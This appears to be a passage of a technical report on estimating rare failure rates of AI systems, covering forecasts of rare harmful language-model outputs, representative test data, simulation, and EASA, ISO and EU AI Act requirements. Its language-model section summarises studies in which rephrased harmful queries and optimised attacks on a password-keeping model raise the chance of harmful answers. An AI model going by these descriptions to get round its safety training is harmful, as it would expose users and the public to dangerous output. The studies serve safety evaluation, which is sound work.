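Based on testing alone, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a one-half chance of running for another 1,000 failure-free hours. To be 99.999999% sure that it will survive a ten-hour flight, one would need about a billion hours of failure-free testing. Other evidence, such as a proof or experience with similar systems, can justify a more favourable starting point, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could make up for so much missing testing.

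Simulation methods such as splitting can estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ inside one ball in minutes. This limit on the overall failure rate still applies, however, because we must estimate the share of real inputs that fall in the tested balls from operational data.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Companies that run language models face a similar problem, because they may test a model on thousands of queries before release, while users send billions. The same query can also produce a different answer each time.

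Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the risk of the most dangerous queries in a large deployment from a small test set. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. They convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln( −ln p )

For each of the ten highest scores, they then compute the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the highest score to expect among n queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for many distributions.

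Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the line predicts a highest probability of about 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. The behaviour would probably never appear in a test that ran each of the 1,000 queries once, but in a deployment with 100,000 queries, one query would produce it about one time in ten.

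Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

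Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model is enough to calculate it. Measuring the probability that the model gives any harmful answer takes much more computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation with importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and reweights the results. On several models, its estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm.

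The altered model must also produce every important kind of harmful answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the estimate can collapse when the altered model rarely produces answers that the original model gives more often. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting instead, and proposes using its estimates for single queries as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

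Angell and colleagues also found that the risk depends heavily on wording. They had another language model rephrase 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.02% to 45%. An operational profile for a language model would therefore have to describe how people phrase their requests as well as what they ask for.

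Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the highest risk among 70% of the rephrased queries from the other 30%. But they split the queries at random, so almost every original question had versions in both groups. The experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not that it can predict the effect of new questions.

Jones and colleagues assume throughout that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest using past queries or a small trial release to achieve this, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

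Even when the distribution is the same, a small test set can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied this in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using a model instructed to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the milder prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive first word for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

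Forecasts become less accurate when the test and deployment distributions differ. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions with a very small Kullback–Leibler divergence can still give very different highest scores once the deployment is large enough.

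They address this by training the model itself to reduce the forecast error, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. This lowered the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. A gentler version of the training lowered it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The training worked almost as well when the test and deployment sets came from different groups of prompts, but it then required samples from the deployment distribution.

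## Arguing that a sample is representative

Estimates of how often a system will fail in real use depend on the claim that the tested inputs resemble those the system will receive. Hore and Barber's impossibility result means that samples alone can't establish this claim for images, so a manufacturer has to argue for it using knowledge of where the inputs come from. An assessor then decides whether the argument is good enough.

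### Random selection from operating logs

As the previous section explained, inputs picked at random from a complete log of real use give a direct bound on the failure rate, provided that use does not change.

Many logs are incomplete. A camera may store pictures only when a motion sensor fires, or delete blurred ones to save space. If a share m of real inputs is missing from the log, and tests on the logged inputs bound their failure rate at b, the overall failure rate can be as high as (1 − m)b + m. With b = 0.1% and m = 2%, this upper limit is about 2.1%.

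A large log can also come from only a few devices. Suppose a log holds a million pictures from 20 trial cameras, and one in ten cameras in the eventual fleet will have a badly fitted lens. There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 has the fault, however many pictures they take.

Users' choices can also skew the log. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared mammogram readings with and without AI support for 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. But the radiologists chose whether to use the AI system for each examination, so the researchers had to reweight the two groups before comparing them. An assessor who sampled only the AI-supported examinations would learn how well the system works on cases that radiologists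 chose for it, which may differ from the cases it would receive if its use became compulsory.

### Coverage of the declared operating domain

Manufacturers often declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. They can then show that their tests include every kind of weather, light and road surface in that domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes one way to check this in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The applicant divides the range of each operating parameter into intervals, which splits the input space into boxes, and counts the data points in each box.

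Coverage measures which conditions the tests include, not how often those conditions occur in real use. Suppose a delivery robot passes 100 tests in each of the 36 combinations of weather, light and road surface in its domain. If each combination were equally common in real use, these 3,600 passes would bound the failure rate at 0.13% with 99% confidence. If the frequencies are unknown, the bound is 4.5%, because the robot might spend all its time in the combination where its network is weakest. Evidence that no combination makes up more than 30% of use would lower the bound to about 1.4%, by Bishop and Povyakalo's formula. All three figures assume that the tests within each combination resemble the real inputs there.

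EASA asks for data that are both complete and representative, and these aims can conflict. One suggested check for completeness is to plot the dataset in two or three dimensions and see whether the points fill the space evenly. The applicant then thins out clusters and adds examples where there are gaps. Representative data should match the real distribution of inputs, which is rarely even. If 95% of landings take place in clear weather, a dataset with equal numbers of clear, foggy and snowy landings is useful for finding faults, but it gives the wrong average unless the tester reweights the results. Reweighting requires knowing how often each condition really occurs, and EASA names the lack of reliable information about this as a major difficulty.

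*Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* notes that it is also unclear whether the datasets used to train and test self-driving cars adequately represent real conditions. It presents a tool that turns a loose description of the intended driving conditions into structured attributes and then looks for these attributes in a dataset. Such a tool can show that a dataset contains no rain, but not whether rain makes up 1% or 30% of real driving.

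Coverage also fails when the list of conditions is incomplete. If nobody thought of a wet lens, a dataset can cover every listed condition without including one. A long list, however, can produce too many combinations to cover. Ten attributes with five values each give 9.8 million. Testers can instead cover every pair of values from different attributes, which takes far fewer tests but can miss a fault that occurs only when low sun, a wet road and a dirty lens are combined.

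### Measured noise and simulated scenes

To justify a perturbation distribution, an engineer can photograph a fixed scene many times with the real camera and measure how the pixel values vary. This replaces a guess about the noise with data for one camera in one set of conditions. Applying the data to other cameras of the same model requires assuming that their noise is similar, including at other temperatures and after years of use. The measurements provide no evidence about which scenes the cameras will record.

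Measuring each pixel separately is not enough. The linear classifier from earlier sections has a failure probability of about 10⁻²³ under independent noise. Suppose an unstable power supply makes whole frames slightly brighter or darker, so that the changes in any two pixels have a correlation of 0.01. The standard deviation of the sum is then 5.6 times as large, and the failure probability rises to about 4%.

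Detecting such a weak correlation between two particular pixels would take tens of thousands of frames. But the average brightness of a frame varies 5.6 times as much as it would under independent noise, which a few dozen frames are enough to reveal. An assessor should therefore ask for measurements of whole frames as well as single pixels.

A simulator can produce rare conditions on demand, with known labels. Engineers can validate it like the autoencoders in the previous section, by running the network on real scenes and on simulated copies of them. They should compare the results scene by scene as well as the overall failure rates. For example, if the network fails on 20 of 1,000 real scenes and on 20 of their copies, but never on both versions of the same scene, the rates match even though the simulator does not reproduce whatever causes the real failures.

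Even a close match between simulated and real data covers only recorded conditions. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, altitudes and loads an aircraft is designed for). Synthetic data is most needed there because real recordings are scarcest, but that scarcity also makes the simulator hardest to validate. EASA makes an exception for networks that stand in for a detailed physical model. Their test data may come entirely from that model, which makes sense because the network's task is to imitate it.

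### Monitoring after release

After release, the manufacturer can observe real inputs and correct earlier estimates. But some of the failures that reveal a mistake may already have done harm.

Monitoring also depends on people noticing failures, since a driver who never learns that a car misread a sign cannot report it. If operators report a share d of all failures, and a million uses pass without a report, the failure rate is at most 4.6/d in a million, with 99% confidence. That is about 5 in a million if they report every failure and 46 if they report one in ten. If d is unknown, the lack of reports proves very little about the failure rate.

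A manufacturer can limit the harm by releasing the system in stages, starting with a few customers. This works best if the early customers resemble the later ones. Volunteers may be unusually careful or use the system only in good weather.

### Repeating a famous data collection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested existing networks on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error cannot explain the ImageNet drop, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 0.7 points at 99% confidence for the 50,000 original test images.

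Recht and colleagues suggested that the new pictures were slightly harder. They thought that researchers tuning their networks to the old test sets over many years was an unlikely cause, because the networks that did best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones too.

For ImageNet, they had collected candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr and asked at least ten online workers whether each one showed the intended class. The share who said yes is the picture's selection frequency. They built three test sets with different selection rules:

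| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original pictures had an average frequency of 0.71. The selection rule alone changed accuracy by about 14 points, and accuracy dropped most on the set whose average frequency was closest to the original's.

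*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) offered an explanation. Ten votes give only a noisy measure of how clearly a picture shows its class, and the Flickr candidates were less clear on average than the ImageNet pictures, which had already passed a selection. Pictures matched on votes can therefore still differ in clarity. For example, suppose workers say yes to a clear picture 90% of the time and to an unclear one 50% of the time. A picture with seven yes votes out of ten then has a 33% chance of being clear if half the pictures in its collection are clear, but an 11% chance if only a fifth are. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop in the paper's analysis unexplained.

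Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) then tested trained people on both sets, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. The people were equally accurate on the old and new pictures, while every network did worse on the new ones. Any remaining difference between the sets seems to have affected networks more than people, so an assessor comparing two sets of pictures by eye may miss a difference that affects a network's accuracy. The problem with noisy votes could also arise in safety testing, for example if a tester matches test images to operating data using an automatic estimate of visibility.

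### What ISO's texts require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It issued a draft in December 2025 (ISO, 2025), and its vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026. ISO still listed the standard as under development in mid-2026, so the text may change.

One method in the draft compares a network's violation probability with a critical probability fixed beforehand, and accepts the network if the violation probability is lower. The draft cites the splitting algorithm of Webb and colleagues and the Last Particle test of Tit and colleagues as examples. Developers choose the critical probability to suit the task and its context, and must justify their choice.

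The draft does not prescribe a confidence level or a minimum number of samples for this comparison. If only a few samples are drawn and all of them pass, the estimate is zero, which is below any critical probability. An assessor should therefore compare the upper bound, not the estimate, with the critical probability.

The draft correctly says that such statistical methods are "not sound" and that they can provide counterexamples. It also says they can explore the entire input space, but no feasible number of draws can do this for images.

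Several clauses of the draft ISO standard call for representative data. Validation data must be complete and representative of the domain, and during operation somebody must regularly collect representative data and check the network against the original thresholds. Developers must also document how they selected, generated or altered their data. However, the draft contains no test of representativeness, neither a statistic for comparing a dataset with real use nor a limit on how much the two may differ. For detailed guidance on data and statistical methods, it refers to other standards, including the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality.

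One of the draft's examples does show that frequencies matter. A speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women may perform differently if 80% of the speakers are men. With hypothetical error rates of 2% for men and 6% for women, the overall rate would fall from 4% to 2.8%. If 80% of the speakers were women instead, it would rise to 5.2%.

In another example, a tester adds Gaussian noise to the images in one part of the test and uniform noise in the other. According to the draft, this does not skew the evaluation, because the underlying images have the same distribution in both parts. That argument is reasonable for the images before noise is added, but the developer still has to show that one of these kinds of noise resembles real disturbances.

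The companion standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), is already in force. It distinguishes between demonstrating robustness, which statistical analysis can do, and proving it, which requires formal analysis. It also notes that a guarantee around one test input does not extend to others in the dataset. Whether the test inputs are representative therefore remains a question about data. The standard's only recommendation on this is that training data be representative of the data expected in use.

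### The EU AI Act and aviation guidance

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the place and setting of use as far as the purpose requires. The Act does not specify how to measure representativeness or how much is sufficient.

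These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that delays them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in the safety components of regulated products. One aim of the delay is to have the necessary technical standards ready first.

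For simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, EASA's concept paper suggests standard statistical tests of whether a sample fits an expected distribution. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the expected and observed shares of values below any given level. With 1,000 images and a 1% significance level, the test detects a mismatch only if this gap exceeds about five percentage points, so a sample can pass despite a considerable difference. EASA also warns that such quantities may not capture enough of an image's content, because nobody can list every possible background.

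For images, the paper mentions a function that returns the probability that a dataset comes from the operating domain. This probability should be high for data from the domain and low for other data. Applicants can check the function without labelled images, but only against the kinds of data they have from outside the domain. EASA advises applicants to set requirements for a technique before choosing it, which makes it harder to choose a test because the data pass it. EASA also expects that assessing completeness will need extensive expert judgement. Its *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a research project on machine learning in aviation, proposes a grid for selecting methods.

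In its guidance on robustness, EASA says formal methods are promising but seem limited to local evaluations in the current state of research. It also expects tests with sensor noise, bad weather and adversarial inputs, and says the level of perturbation used to measure stability should be representative of the operating domain.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and invited comments until 12 August 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet responded to comments on them as of September 2026. EASA wrote that proposal in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal will apply the general rules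 to individual areas of aviation.

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) describes a private certification scheme that requires an explicit distribution. The certification company TÜV Austria developed it with researchers in Linz and Hagenberg. The assessment should define the distribution of the application domain, set minimum performance levels based on risk, and test the final model on independent random samples. An assessor can then see the assumed frequencies, but somebody must still show that the samples come from the stated distribution and that this distribution matches real use.

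### From a statistical bound to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Zhao emphasises that safety is a property of the whole system, which may include backup equipment and human oversight, so a bound on a network's violation probability can only be one part of the argument.

The engineer starts with a measure of failure for the whole system, such as dangerous failures per hour, and a tolerable level. Standards such as IEC 61508 set these levels according to how critical the function is. The engineer then works backwards to the settings of the robustness test. The distributions of centres and disturbances should follow the operational profile, and the radius should come from the system's specification. The test should count as errors only outcomes that would be failures of the system. For example,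 a robot that misreads one video frame of a stop sign but reads the next twenty correctly may still stop in time.

Suppose a delivery robot passes 20 signs an hour and misreads at most one in 1,000, and a digital map catches 99% of the misreadings. Then at most 0.0002 misreadings per hour go uncaught, or one every 5,000 hours. But the 99% must hold for the signs that the network misreads. Roadworks can both bring unfamiliar signs and make the map out of date. If the map then catches only half of the misreadings, up to one misreading every 100 hours goes uncaught.

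The engineer must also carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the final claim. Most sampling methods give a confidence level for the violation probability, but Zhao considers it an open research question how to combine such results rigorously into a system-level claim, and calls for complete case studies.

The claim that the sample is representative rarely comes with a confidence level, although doubt about it can outweigh the other sources of uncertainty. An assessor might be 95% sure that the robot misreads at most one sign in 1,000, but know nothing about the failure rate if that is wrong. The assessor's probability that the robot misreads the next sign could then be as high as 5.1%. Ten times as many passing tests could tighten the bound to one in 10,000, but if the doubt about the sample stayed the same, the 5.1% would fall only to 5.0%. To lower it much further, the manufacturer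 needs better evidence that the tests resemble real use, or a backup that works even when the network fails.
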